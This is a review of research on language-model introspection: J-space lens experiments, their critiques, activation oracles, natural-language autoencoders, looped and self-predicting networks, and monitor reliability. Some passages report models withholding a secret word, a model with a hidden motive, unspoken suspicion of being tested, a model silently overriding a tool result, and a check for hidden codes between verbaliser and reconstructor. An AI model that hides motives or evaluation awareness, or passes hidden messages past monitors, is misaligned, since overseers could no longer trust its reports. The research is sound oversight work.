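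That result is not very surprising, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's words. Adding the direction for "rugby" ought to make the model say "rugby". The team learned more by splitting the vector for a whole concept into a J-space part, built from 16 lens vectors, and a remainder. They obtained the concept's vector by recording the activations just before the model responded to requests such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

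The team scaled a concept's J-space part and the remainder to the same size, then counted how often swapping each one put the new item among the model's five most likely answers. The J-space part succeeded on 59% of trials and the remainder on 5%, compared with 88% for pure lens vectors. If every part of a concept were equally available for report, either piece should have worked in the swap.

The equal scaling helps the J-space part, which is normally only about a quarter as long as the remainder. The percentages therefore compare the two parts at equal strength and don't measure how much each contributes in ordinary use. Even so, the remainder holds most of what distinguishes rugby from other concepts, and it had almost no effect on the report.

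The team suspected that even the remaining 5% passed through the J-space, because later layers might detect the concept in the remainder and write it back in. To block this, they held the relevant lens coordinates at their values from an undisturbed run, at every position and layer. The effect of the remainder fell to zero. However, in the last few layers, a word's lens vector is nearly the same as the direction that makes the model output the word. Holding that coordinate fixed there would tend to stop the model from outputting "rugby" whatever route the concept had taken.

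The team found the same pattern with a version of concept injection. They told the model that someone might have planted a thought, began its reply with a claim to have detected one, and let it name the thought. When they added the lens vector for "lightning" while the model was reading the user's message, it named lightning, but it didn't mention lightning earlier in the reply. Lens vectors produced the right name on most trials, and J-space parts did so nearly as often. Remainders rarely did, even at several times the strength. Because the reply already asserted that there was a thought, this experiment tests whether a model can name a change to its state, not whether it notices one.

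### The same representations in silent reasoning

These experiments would give the same results if the J-space affected only the model's statements about its thoughts. The larger claim also requires the J-space to play a role when the model produces other text.

One of the team's prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer, the model must work out that the animal is a spider, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. "Spider" appeared in the lens partway through the network. When the team swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping the unstated step produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

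Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model uses the animal to find the number. If the vector for "ant" simply had some "6" mixed into it, the two swaps should take effect at the same depth.

The team then split the unspoken concepts into parts, as they had done in the report experiment:

| What the team swapped | New item among the five likeliest reports | New answer to a two-step question |
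|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The drop from 28% to 6% is better evidence than the drop from 5% to zero. To get the first drop, the team fixed the coordinates of the unspoken step, such as China, but not those of the answer. The model could still produce the new answer if it could reach it another way, but it seldom could. The 28% also means that the model can sometimes translate information from outside the J-space into it.

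A single entry in the J-space can also serve several purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of the 48 trials with countries and none of the 48 with numbers.

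The failure of the number swaps matters for explanations of arithmetic. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed the intermediate results 21 and 42 in the right order, followed by 49, so the J-space can evidently hold such results. But Gurnee and colleagues can't say whether the swaps failed because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the lens vectors for number words don't match the model's working representation of those numbers.

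The overlap between reasoning and report is still the strongest part of the case, because the definition of the lens does not guarantee it. The team also tested the overlap in the other direction, using training that changed only what a model would say if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. This training improved the model's honesty.

### Using a rule and naming it

A model can apply a rule of grammar without having a name for the rule in its J-space. The team showed this by giving Sonnet 4.5 the same short passage after asking it either to predict the next word or to name a property of the passage, such as a place in the syntax that calls for an adjective. Predicting the next word required respecting that property. They then read the lens at every token of the passage and counted the positions where the property's name was among the ten top-ranked tokens.

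The question had to come before the passage, because a question at the end couldn't have affected the readings.

In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the word, the model correctly supplied "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens anywhere in the passage. When asked what part of speech would come next, it answered "adjective", and related tokens appeared in the lens at three positions. Another passage called for a past-tense verb. The model continued it correctly without "past" appearing in the lens, but "past" did appear when the model was asked when the events took place.

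Four more passages, including two that tested tone and register, gave similar results. The model continued a passage in British spelling with "colour" and a plural clause with a suitable verb, but the name of the property being tested appeared at few positions or none. The name appeared at several positions when the model was asked to name the property.

The model was therefore sensitive to the property under both questions, and the question determined whether the property's name entered the J-space. Choosing an adjective and saying "the next word is an adjective" seem to need different representations. Similarly, a fluent speaker can put an adjective in the right place without thinking the word "adjective", and some speakers have never learned the word. The model can bring the name in when a task calls for it, so the name's absence during the prediction task doesn't mean that the model can't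 state the rule.

Six passages is a small sample, and Gurnee and colleagues give no overall rate. The lens could also miss a label that is present in another form. Gurnee and colleagues found firmer evidence in a similar task with eleven passages, where they intervened as well as reading the lens. A model that continues text with a fixed line width has to keep track of each line's length. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not change where it broke the line. When the team asked for the line's length, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

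These experiments don't show where the label comes from. It could come from the state that is steering the model towards an adjective, which would ground the report in that state. The model could also derive the label by analysing the passage, as a teacher can analyse someone else's sentence. Both explanations fit the results of the paired questions, because the researchers changed the question but not the state that picks the word. To distinguish them, someone would have to change that state while keeping the text the same, and check whether the label also changed.

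In another of the team's experiments, the label appeared without the property. The team told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, and "Python" rose sharply in the lens. Their measure of how Python-like the code looked in the rest of the activations hardly moved, although genuine Python code moved it a great deal. The reverse happened with tense, where a real past-tense sentence strongly shifted the measure for tense but left "past" far down the lens's list.

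The model's answers about a passage can also be inconsistent with how it continues the passage. The team showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked, the model said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into it. The team found this pattern across eight passages.

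This complicates the claim that the J-space grounds self-reports. The report "French" and the choice of Hugo both depended on an internal state, but the Spanish prose depended on something else. A model in this condition would give a false account of what it was writing, even though the account came straight from its J-space. The label and the prose usually agree in ordinary use, but that depends on whatever process puts the right label into the J-space, which Gurnee and colleagues say they have not identified. Until someone does, their results are good evidence that a model can report what is in its J-space, but weaker evidence that the contents match the underlying processing.

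Dehaene and Naccache connect this to the model that added 36 and 59 using one method but described a different one. They compare it with experiments in which people confidently explain choices they never made. They suspect that the J-space has a similar limit, though they think there is still little evidence for this.

### What the lens can miss

The lens has one vector per token, so it can only show a concept that has a single token. "Photosynthesis" shows up as "phot", and "prompt injection" as two separate entries that a reader has to put together. The team therefore built a variant by having Claude write passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 words and averaging the model's activations at the point where the word would come. With these vectors they could replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven while the model processed a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, which changed the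 answer from "Russian" to "German". The variant has its own faults, such as showing the answer too soon, in early layers, but it shows that a blank reading from the original lens is weak evidence that a concept is missing.

The lens also gives a list of words without showing how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a fact about spiders or to a story about eight people running from a spider. This seriously limits its use in explaining how a model can describe its methods, because a description of addition has to give the order of the steps and how each used the previous result. The experiments show that models can report and reason with individual concepts, but provide much less evidence about whether a model represents a whole procedure in a form it can put into words.

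Gurnee and colleagues report that other parts of the network amplify lens vectors up to ten times as strongly as random directions, and they take this as a sign that the J-space broadcasts information widely. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness and moral status in AI systems, object that a method that looks for directions with large effects on output should be expected to find influential ones. Each of those directions could have its influence through a separate route.

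Butlin, Shiller and colleagues separate three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for both reasoning and report, and they think the evidence for it is strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, with shared machinery that controls what enters and where it goes. The strongest is that the stream works like the workspace in the neuroscientific theory, connecting a set of specialised modules. They find the evidence for a stream suggestive but not yet convincing, and Gurnee and colleagues report no evidence of clearly separate modules. The dispute over self-reports mostly depends on the weakest claim, because a mechanism that links a state to a report would count even if each concept had a separate mechanism.

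Nanda and two of his students tried the lens on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the detailed results were mixed. Swapping a concept shifted the model's reports in the expected direction, but only weakly. Tests with multilingual text and spelling mistakes worked, while those with poetry and arithmetic failed. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer had more effect than swapping the unspoken step, so there was no clear evidence that the model used the step to find the answer. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that some of the failures came from experimental error or from using a weaker model. The best evidence that a model's reports and reasoning share representations therefore still comes from Anthropic's tests on its own models.

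### How far the comparison with the brain goes

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the version of global workspace theory that describes how neurons might implement it, call the discovery of the J-space a landmark in consciousness research. They are struck that the J-space formed in training without anyone designing it, perhaps because any system that has to reuse intermediate results benefits from a shared place to put them. They also had doubts about an early draft, and the Anthropic team ran new experiments in response.

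When a stimulus is on the edge of awareness, brain activity tends either to spread widely or to die away, with little in between. Neuroscientists call this ignition, and Dehaene and Naccache questioned whether concepts entered the J-space in the same all-or-nothing way. The team blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions and put the blends into ordinary sentences. In the lower layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions. From about layer 38, where the lens starts to give sensible readings, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold. The team measured this without using the lens, so the result also suggests that the start of the band is a real feature of the network.

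They also thought that 25 concepts was a lot, given that human working memory holds three or four items. But many of the 25 were aspects of one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all layers, and only one or two in any single layer. Giving the model two tasks at once caused some interference. It could hold two concepts easily, but when it had to do a sum while thinking about a concept, the answer to the sum appeared in the lens on 72% of trials instead of 95%.

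In another test, from research on deliberate control, the model read a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then had to name either the country the sentence implied or a different one. When the researchers removed the vector for "France" from the early part of the band, the model could still name France when asked for the implied country. But when asked for a different country, it wrongly answered "France" about five times as often as before. The early representation seems to be needed for avoiding the word but not for producing it.

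One remaining difference is that loops between brain regions can keep a thought active for as long as it is needed, while a forward pass runs through the model's layers once. Gurnee and colleagues reply that successive layers can act like successive turns of a loop, though only for as many turns as there are layers. To go on longer, the model has to write text and read it back. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this reduces the difference, but they also point out that models lack a body and lasting memories of particular events.

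The most important part of their commentary for self-reports distinguishes two abilities. There is good evidence for the first, which is making a piece of information available throughout the system. The second is self-monitoring, in which a system gathers information about its own states and uses it, and they see only "preliminary signatures" of this.

The best known of these comes from telling the model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copies an unrelated sentence. The bridge usually appeared in the lens anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared, on 93% of trials, as did words beginning with "damn", on 82%. In the same model before post-training the figures were 17% and 30%, and neither kind of word appeared when the instruction was to think about the bridge. Gurnee and colleagues don't conclude that the model noticed its own lapse, because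 an instruction to suppress a thought might make words about failure appear whether or not the model fails. They didn't test whether the words depended on the lapse.

A state in a model's J-space is available for report, but the model evidently does not always report it. The team asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then started the model's reply with the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens. In 88% of cases the model still argued for the option it had been given, and it never argued for the one it had preferred.

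The team also removed the strongest J-space contents while models described their own stream of consciousness. The writing stayed fluent but became flatter and more mechanical. The same happened when the models described a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. So the J-space supports vivid descriptions of experience in general, and the change in the self-descriptions is not evidence that they reported anything inside the model.

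Most of what the lens finds is about the subject at hand. An entry for "spider" represents spiders, not the fact that the model is thinking about them. Words such as "thinking" and "focused" sometimes appear beside the concept a model is holding in mind, but Gurnee and colleagues say this is not the norm. They leave open whether the J-space contains second-order representations, which are about the model's own states, or only ordinary ones that the model can put into words.

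## Proposed architectures that would give a model access to its own processing

If ordinary training has left models with only a partial ability to report on themselves, engineers could try to add a mechanism that connects their reports to their processing. Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, treat introspection as an engineering problem. They imagine a mind that perceives, believes and wants things but can't represent its own states, and ask what someone could install so that it can.

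Possible devices for giving a model access to its own processing differ along three dimensions. A device is more *direct* when fewer steps separate it from what it measures. A mercury thermometer responds to the temperature itself, while a weather app shows a number that has passed through many intermediate steps. A device's output can be more or less *conceptual*, ranging from something like a raw sensation to something like a belief that can combine with other beliefs. A device is more *flexible* the more the rest of the system can change how it works. A language model that answers questions about itself needs conceptual output at some point, because its answer is a sentence.

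There are five main designs.

| Design | What it reads | What does the reading | Route into the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached reader | Activations at chosen tokens | A second language model | Its sentences, if someone adds them to the conversation |
| Looped network | The output of the late layers | The same layers, run again | The last run's token probabilities |
| Self-predicting network | Its own activations | Extra output units | None in the networks tested |
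| Self-referential network | Its own weights | The network itself | None, since it outputs only activations |
| Purpose-built monitor | Whatever the designer connects | A dedicated module | The part that writes text reads the module |

### A reader that turns activations into sentences

In 2022 the engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that Google's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. *Language models and consciousness*, a blog post written in reply, argues that a language model has no more access to its own workings than to anyone else's. It suggests connecting the model to a system that examines the model's internal states, so that the model could describe them truthfully. The post would call such a model "functionally conscious", meaning only that it has information about itself that it doesn't have about others.

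Researchers have since built the examining system. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. They record activations from a target model and write a prompt for the oracle that has a placeholder for each one, followed by a question such as whether the text is positive. After the oracle's second layer, they add each recorded activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the matching placeholder:

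h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives *v* the same length as *h*, whichever layer *v* came from. The oracle starts as a copy of the target model, and the team trains an adapter for it on about a million examples with known answers. Some examples are questions about instructions the target model received, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and others require the oracle to give the words just before or after the recorded ones.

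The team tested the oracles on models trained to withhold information, including one group trained to help users guess a word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of interpreting activations, although it had not been trained on activations from models like these.

Another test used models that had learned facts about 100 fictional people. The oracle received activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name, and had to give facts such as the person's favourite food. For the open models, it answered correctly about 14% of the time, whereas the models themselves correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the same facts. One likely reason is that an oracle can only read information that is active, and a name alone may not activate everything the model has stored about the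 person.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text. Even a correct answer would then contain nothing about the model that a person couldn't work out from the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues add that their oracles often guess wrongly and rarely express uncertainty, which they weren't trained to do.

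Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train a reader mostly without known answers. Their system, from Anthropic, has two parts. A verbaliser turns an activation *h* into a written description *z*. A reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the average error:

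L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here AR(z) is the rebuilt activation. To score the result, the team calculates how much of the variation in the activations the descriptions preserve:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

A score of 0 means a system does no better than always guessing the average activation h̄, and a score of 1 is perfect. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective does not require the description to be true, or even readable. The verbaliser wrote nonsense without preparation, so the team first trained it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Opus to read a passage and list what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of it. The verbaliser therefore began by imitating another model's guesses, and sceptics suspect that ordinary self-reports are something similar. Only the later training, where the reward comes from rebuilding the activation, gives a reason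 to think that the verbaliser's sentences depend on what the activation contains.

### Why "rabbit"?

One of the team's examples shows how a reader could help a model explain its choice of word. Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and ended the second line with "rabbit". If a user asks why, the model can answer that rabbits eat carrots and that the word rhymes with "grab it". Anyone could work that out from the poem, but the poem doesn't show when the model settled on the word.

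The verbaliser gave some evidence about this. Before the second line was written, it used the activation at the line break to describe a verse that was probably about a rabbit. To test whether that activation affected the poem's ending, the team edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the resulting activations as a steering vector at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the end of the poem, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The team counts the steering as successful only about half the time, and some of the new endings were odd.

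The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector may only have made the model more likely to write that word. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but code in the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Opus almost always gave an even one. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, odd answers became more common. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using, although the behaviour was fragile and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

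For the model itself to use this information, software would have to save the activation at the line break, run the verbaliser on it, and add the description to the conversation before the model answered. The model could then write that it had "rabbit" in mind before starting the second line, and that statement would depend on the saved activation. If an experimenter changed the activation but kept the poem the same, the description and the answer should both change.

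The descriptions can contain errors. The one for the rabbit poem also mentions a "Foolish poetry!" header that was not in the prompt. Someone has to choose which activations to read, and a person investigating the word "rabbit" might look at that word and not at the line break. Reading every activation would take a lot of computation, since each one produces about 500 tokens of description. The results also depend on the layer. In a model with a hidden motive, descriptions from a verbaliser trained on a layer just before the midpoint included the motive, while those from verbalisers trained on layers two-thirds of the way up included only the habits it produced.

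The model might also ignore the inserted description if it already has an explanation for "rabbit". Something similar happened in another of the team's cases, where they rigged a calculating tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus 4.6 used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbaliser and a separate method both suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and given that more weight than the tool's result.

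Even an accurate description would only partly answer the question. It might show that "rabbit" was active at the line break, but not how the model arrived at that word rather than "habit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions cover what an activation contains but give no insight into the algorithms a model runs.

### Who gains access

Researchers currently use these readers to study a model's processing, without giving the model itself access to it. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. On seven of 16 sets of tests, the readers' descriptions suggested this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, even though the model never wrote it.

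Kammerer and Frankish require that a system be able to use information about its own mind to control its behaviour. Scientists who learn about their own minds from brain scans don't meet this requirement, because with present technology the results usually arrive too late to be of use. An attached reader is like the scanner. Feeding its descriptions back to the model during the conversation would be like giving the scientist a live display, and the combined system could then meet the requirement.

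It would still fail stricter tests. Lindsey requires the influence to run inside the network, but here it arrives as text. Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, requires privileged access, meaning that a model must explain itself more accurately than another model could with the same resources. Here, any other model could read the same description and give the same answer. The reader may still have some advantage, because it starts as a copy of the model it reads. Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models explained their own computations better than a different model did.

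Li would prefer a single model that explains itself, partly because users may lose trust if the chatbot reports one thought and a separate tool reports another. But that disagreement is useful to someone checking on the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that asking the model directly relies on its honesty and lets it draw new conclusions from the whole conversation, while the verbaliser reads one activation. Routing the verbaliser's description through the model would give up that independence. A separate verbaliser therefore suits people who want to catch a model hiding something, but those who want the model's own statements to depend on its states need to connect the two.

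### Running the layers again

Looped designs don't use intermediate sentences. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Introspection in LLMs* asks whether a network whose information only flows forward can introspect at all. The researcher who replies had expected that it couldn't, but began looking for possible mechanisms after seeing some positive results. Even if it can, a state that forms in its late layers has few layers left to read it.

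A looped transformer gives that state more room by running the same stack of layers several times before predicting a token:

x<sup>(r)</sup> = F(x<sup>(r−1)</sup>), for r = 1, …, R

The model runs its stack of layers, *F*, for *R* rounds and predicts the next token from *x*<sup>(R)</sup>, the residual stream after the final round. The early layers in round 2 receive what the late layers produced in round 1. In Kammerer and Frankish's terms, this is a very direct device, and its output is non-conceptual until the final round turns it into words.

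Looping loosens the transformer's one-way restriction but does not remove it. In the usual version, attention in round 2 reads the round-2 states of other positions. A 24-layer network run four times therefore has the same information routes as an ordinary 96-layer network whose weights repeat, and what it computes in round 4 at one token can't enter round 1 at the next. The feedback memory of Fan, Lavril and colleagues goes further by blending the states of all the layers at each earlier token into one vector, which every layer can read at later tokens. This prevents the hardware from processing all the positions in a training text at once.

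In *Loop as a Bridge*, Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) tested whether looping helps a model state what its activations contain. They used Ouro, a family of looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, and varied the number of rounds from one to eight. In one experiment, the models judged whether an answer was safe or whether a maths solution was correct. Chen and colleagues compared these verdicts with those of a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations.

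The best possible probe is at least as accurate as the model's own verdict, because the model computes its verdict from its last layer and a probe could copy that computation. With more rounds, the gap between them shrank both because the verdicts became more accurate and because the probes slowly became less accurate. Chen and colleagues suggest that looping partly degrades the information in the activations. Looping could also have moved the information into a form that their probes, which read a single layer, could not detect.

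This experiment provides limited evidence about self-knowledge because Ouro's verdicts were about text it had not written, rather than its own processing. A different model wrote the maths solutions, and the safety examples came from an existing dataset.

Their other experiment bears on self-reports more directly. They injected 50 concepts into Ouro, one at a time, in every round, and asked whether it noticed a thought and what the thought was about. The model got better at naming the concept only when they injected it in the final round. It was also more likely to notice injections near the end, even after they subtracted false alarms. If later rounds had detected what earlier rounds produced, early injections should have been easier to report, because more rounds remained to detect them.

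The success in the final round may not be introspection either, since a vector added just before the output can directly make the model more likely to name the concept. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) found that the states of other looped models match the vocabulary most closely at the end of a loop, which fits this explanation.

States from early rounds can still affect what a looped model does. *Inside the Loop* (2026) trained small looped models to follow a chain of links through a shuffled list. Given enough rounds, most took about one step per round. Probes could read the intermediate steps, and activation patching showed that the models used them. However, Chen and colleagues' results give no evidence that a looped model can also report an early state. They tested only one family of models and think better training could change the result.

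In a looped model, the plan to write "rabbit" could form at the line break in round 1 and reach the early layers there in round 2. Those layers could turn it into something easier to report, such as a record that the model had chosen the word in advance. When the user asked why the model wrote "rabbit", attention could retrieve that record without an outside program deciding where to look. But nothing in the design makes the network keep such a record, and Ouro's failure to name concepts from earlier rounds suggests that ordinary training doesn't produce one. An experimenter could test whether the explanation depends on the plan by planting a "mouse" plan in an early round, keeping the words of the poem fixed, and checking whether the explanation changes.

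### Networks that predict themselves

If looping only creates an opportunity for a network to read its own states, training could reward it for doing so. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, gave small networks the extra task of predicting their own activations. The networks' main task was to classify handwritten digits, photographs or film reviews. Extra output units produced a prediction *â* of the activations *a* in a chosen part of the network, and training reduced the combined error:

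L = w<sub>c</sub>L<sub>c</sub> + (w<sub>s</sub>/n) ‖â − a‖²

L<sub>c</sub> is the error on the main task, *n* is the number of activations to predict, and the two *w* terms set how much each task counts.

The networks became simpler. The weights in their final layers clustered more tightly, and the estimated number of parameters they effectively used fell. Accuracy on the main task mostly stayed about the same, but the smallest digit networks learned it poorly when self-prediction counted for too much.

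This happens because both *â* and *a* in the equation depend on the network's weights, so training can reduce the error by improving the prediction or by making the activations easier to predict. The digit networks could also, in principle, copy the activations, because the layer they had to predict fed directly into the output units. A network can therefore reach a low error without representing anything about how it works.

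A language model trained like this might choose words in a simpler way, and its reports could be accurate partly for that reason. Li regards a similar effect as a benefit, because a model whose behavior matches its explanations is more predictable. But the reports would then describe the retrained model, so researchers couldn't rely on them to learn how the original chose "rabbit".

The prediction is also only a list of numbers, and someone would still have to connect it to the model's language. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) has a network predict how its function would change if someone altered part of its structure. This is closer to an explanation, because explaining why a model chose "rabbit" partly means saying what it would have written if something inside it had been different.

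### Networks that read their own weights

None of these designs lets a network inspect the weights that store its general methods, which are what a question like "how do you usually add?" is about. *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight-Change Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 1993) describes a network that can. Some of its output units select a weight to inspect, and an input unit receives the value. Other units change weights. The network also receives its own errors as input, so it can learn to improve the way it learns.

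Schmidhuber wrote that the network could "speak" about its weights, but only in the sense that their values become activations, not that it produces sentences. On Kammerer and Frankish's map, the device is direct, non-conceptual and about as flexible as possible, because the network can rewrite the part that reads the weights. This also makes its reports hard to rely on, since the method of reading may change between reports.

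The practical obstacles are large. A companion paper, *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, reports that the learning algorithm needs a great deal of computation at every step. Almost thirty years later, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022) returned to the idea in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* and noted that there had been few if any practical studies of it. A modern language model has billions of weights, and knowing the value of any one of them explains almost nothing about how the model adds or rhymes. A network that could read all its weights would still need something like a verbaliser to turn them into an explanation.

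### A purpose-built monitor

Theories of consciousness suggest other parts that a designer could add. One such addition, from global workspace theory, is a small shared store that specialised modules write to and read from. The J-space may already partly serve as this store, but it formed in training, and much of the model's processing happens outside it. A stricter design could let the part that chooses words and the part that explains the choice get a plan only from the store. If the model planned to write "rabbit", its choice of the word and its report of the plan would then depend on the same entry. However, the model still couldn't report what happened inside a module, and forcing every grammatical decision through a small store would probably make it worse at writing.

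Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. A monitor based on these theories would take a model's plan as input and produce a second-order representation of it, roughly "I am planning to write 'rabbit'". To train the monitor, developers would need examples of states with correct labels, but they rarely know what state a model is in unless they induced it themselves.

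The closest thing researchers have built comes from Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, which holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention and that people draw on this model when they say they are aware of something. Premakumar and colleagues, including Graziano, review experiments in which artificial agents learned to predict their own attention. This helped the agents control their attention, and it improved their performance modestly when they worked alone and much more when they had to cooperate. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) proposes that this may be because learning to predict one's own attention also helps in predicting other agents' attention. The agents did not describe their attention in words, so the experiments show that monitoring attention can be useful, but not that it would improve self-reports.

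A designer also has to decide what terms a monitor should use. Kammerer and Frankish call the distinctions and descriptions available to a device its repertoire, and stress that it need not resemble ours. A computer can easily track how much memory it is using or when a file last changed, but people can't introspect how much energy a thought uses or the date they formed a belief. A repertoire borrowed from people could make a monitor's reports misleading. If the only terms available for addition were "carry" and "column", a monitor on Claude 3.5 Haiku could not report that one route estimated the sum's size while another found its last digit.

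Their definition is broad enough to include very different devices, as long as the system can use the results. In *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, the philosopher Daniel Stoljar argues that the definition is too general to mark out a research programme. The map is still useful to an engineer because it separates choices that the word "introspection" groups together.

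### What checks the monitor?

Any of these devices could be wrong. If a monitor indicates that the model planned to write "rabbit", it seems that a second device has to check the monitor, a third has to check the second, and so on. Schmidhuber's design lets the network inspect the weights it uses for inspection, but this doesn't end the regress, because a faulty inspection mechanism could also misread its own weights.

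The usual reply is that a monitor only has to be reliable. A thermometer is informative as long as its reading rises and falls with the temperature, and it doesn't need a second thermometer inside it. People have to test it, for example in melting ice, but not every time they use it. Similarly, researchers could put a model into known states, measure how often the monitor reports them correctly, and then rely on it within the range they tested.

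Counting correct reports is not enough, because a monitor that always announced a plan would never miss one. *Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* (2023) recommends methods from psychology that separate the ability to introspect from a general tendency to answer one way. A standard measure of this kind compares the hit rate *H* with the false-alarm rate *F*:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function *z* converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A monitor that reports a plan in 90% of cases where there is one and in 85% of cases where there isn't scores about 0.25. A monitor that reports 60% of plans but raises a false alarm in only 5% of cases without one scores about 1.9, so it is far better at telling whether there is a plan, even though it misses more of them.

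Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' reconstructor rebuilds an activation from its description, and a program compares the result with the original, so the check doesn't require another interpreter. But the comparison tests the description as a whole. During training, the rebuilt activations became more accurate, while the rate of false claims about the input text stayed roughly the same. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, and the team calls this a weak check on any single claim.

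The verbaliser and reconstructor could also have developed a private code that hid information in ordinary-looking sentences. To test for this, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so there is little sign of such a code so far.

The reliability reply is harder to defend for states that nobody planted. Researchers can check a claim about the input by reading the input, and they found that statements about a text's general theme were more often right than statements about details. They can't directly check whether a model had a plan, so they have to assume that a monitor that works on known states also works on natural ones. Kammerer and Frankish note that an artificial system vulnerable to attack might benefit from several independent monitors on the same process. Agreement between monitors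 would make the assumption safer, but monitors that all start as copies of the same model could share its mistakes.

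## Training methods meant to make self-descriptions follow internal states

Rewarding an ordinary transformer for describing itself accurately might make its self-descriptions depend on how it produces text, with no need for added parts such as monitors or attached readers. Post-training already adjusts a model's weights to make good answers more likely, and developers could include questions about the model itself.

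Whether training makes a model's self-descriptions follow its internal states depends on the training examples. Suppose two examples have the same text but different internal states, and so different correct self-reports. A model that doesn't use the state can't reliably get both right, so training can reduce the error only by building or strengthening a connection from the state to the answer. But if the correct answer can be inferred from the text, the model can learn to do that instead, and training may not change its access to its own states.

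### The original proposal

The idea goes back to *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023), which suggested training a language model on questions about itself whose answers people can check, and then asking it questions whose answers they can't. Perez and Long wanted evidence on whether AI systems have states that would matter morally, such as pain or desires. They suggested the training because, although what people say is the main evidence for such states in humans, a language model that writes "I am in pain" may only be imitating human text or giving an answer that human raters liked.

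Some of the checkable questions are about the model's abilities, such as whether it knows more about one topic than another or whether it wrote a given passage. Others are about its processing, such as which part of the input most influenced an answer or whether it uses wheels to decide if a picture shows a car. Developers would leave whole categories of question out of training and test the model on those. If a model had learned to apply "uncertainty" and "task performance" to itself, and could then correctly answer held-out questions about what had influenced its answers, there would be some reason to take it seriously when it applied "desire" to itself.

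Perez and Long saw two shortcuts a model could take. It might have read about itself or similar models, so developers should filter such text out of the training data. It might also produce many answers and draw conclusions from them, as an outsider could, so developers should limit how much it can write before answering. To measure what remains, they proposed training a second version on matching questions that need no self-knowledge, for example about "the average accuracy" on a maths exam instead of "your average accuracy". The comparison is then a ratio:

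P(first version claims the state) / P(second version claims the state)

A ratio well above 1 would mean that practice at answering questions about itself had made the model more likely to claim the state.

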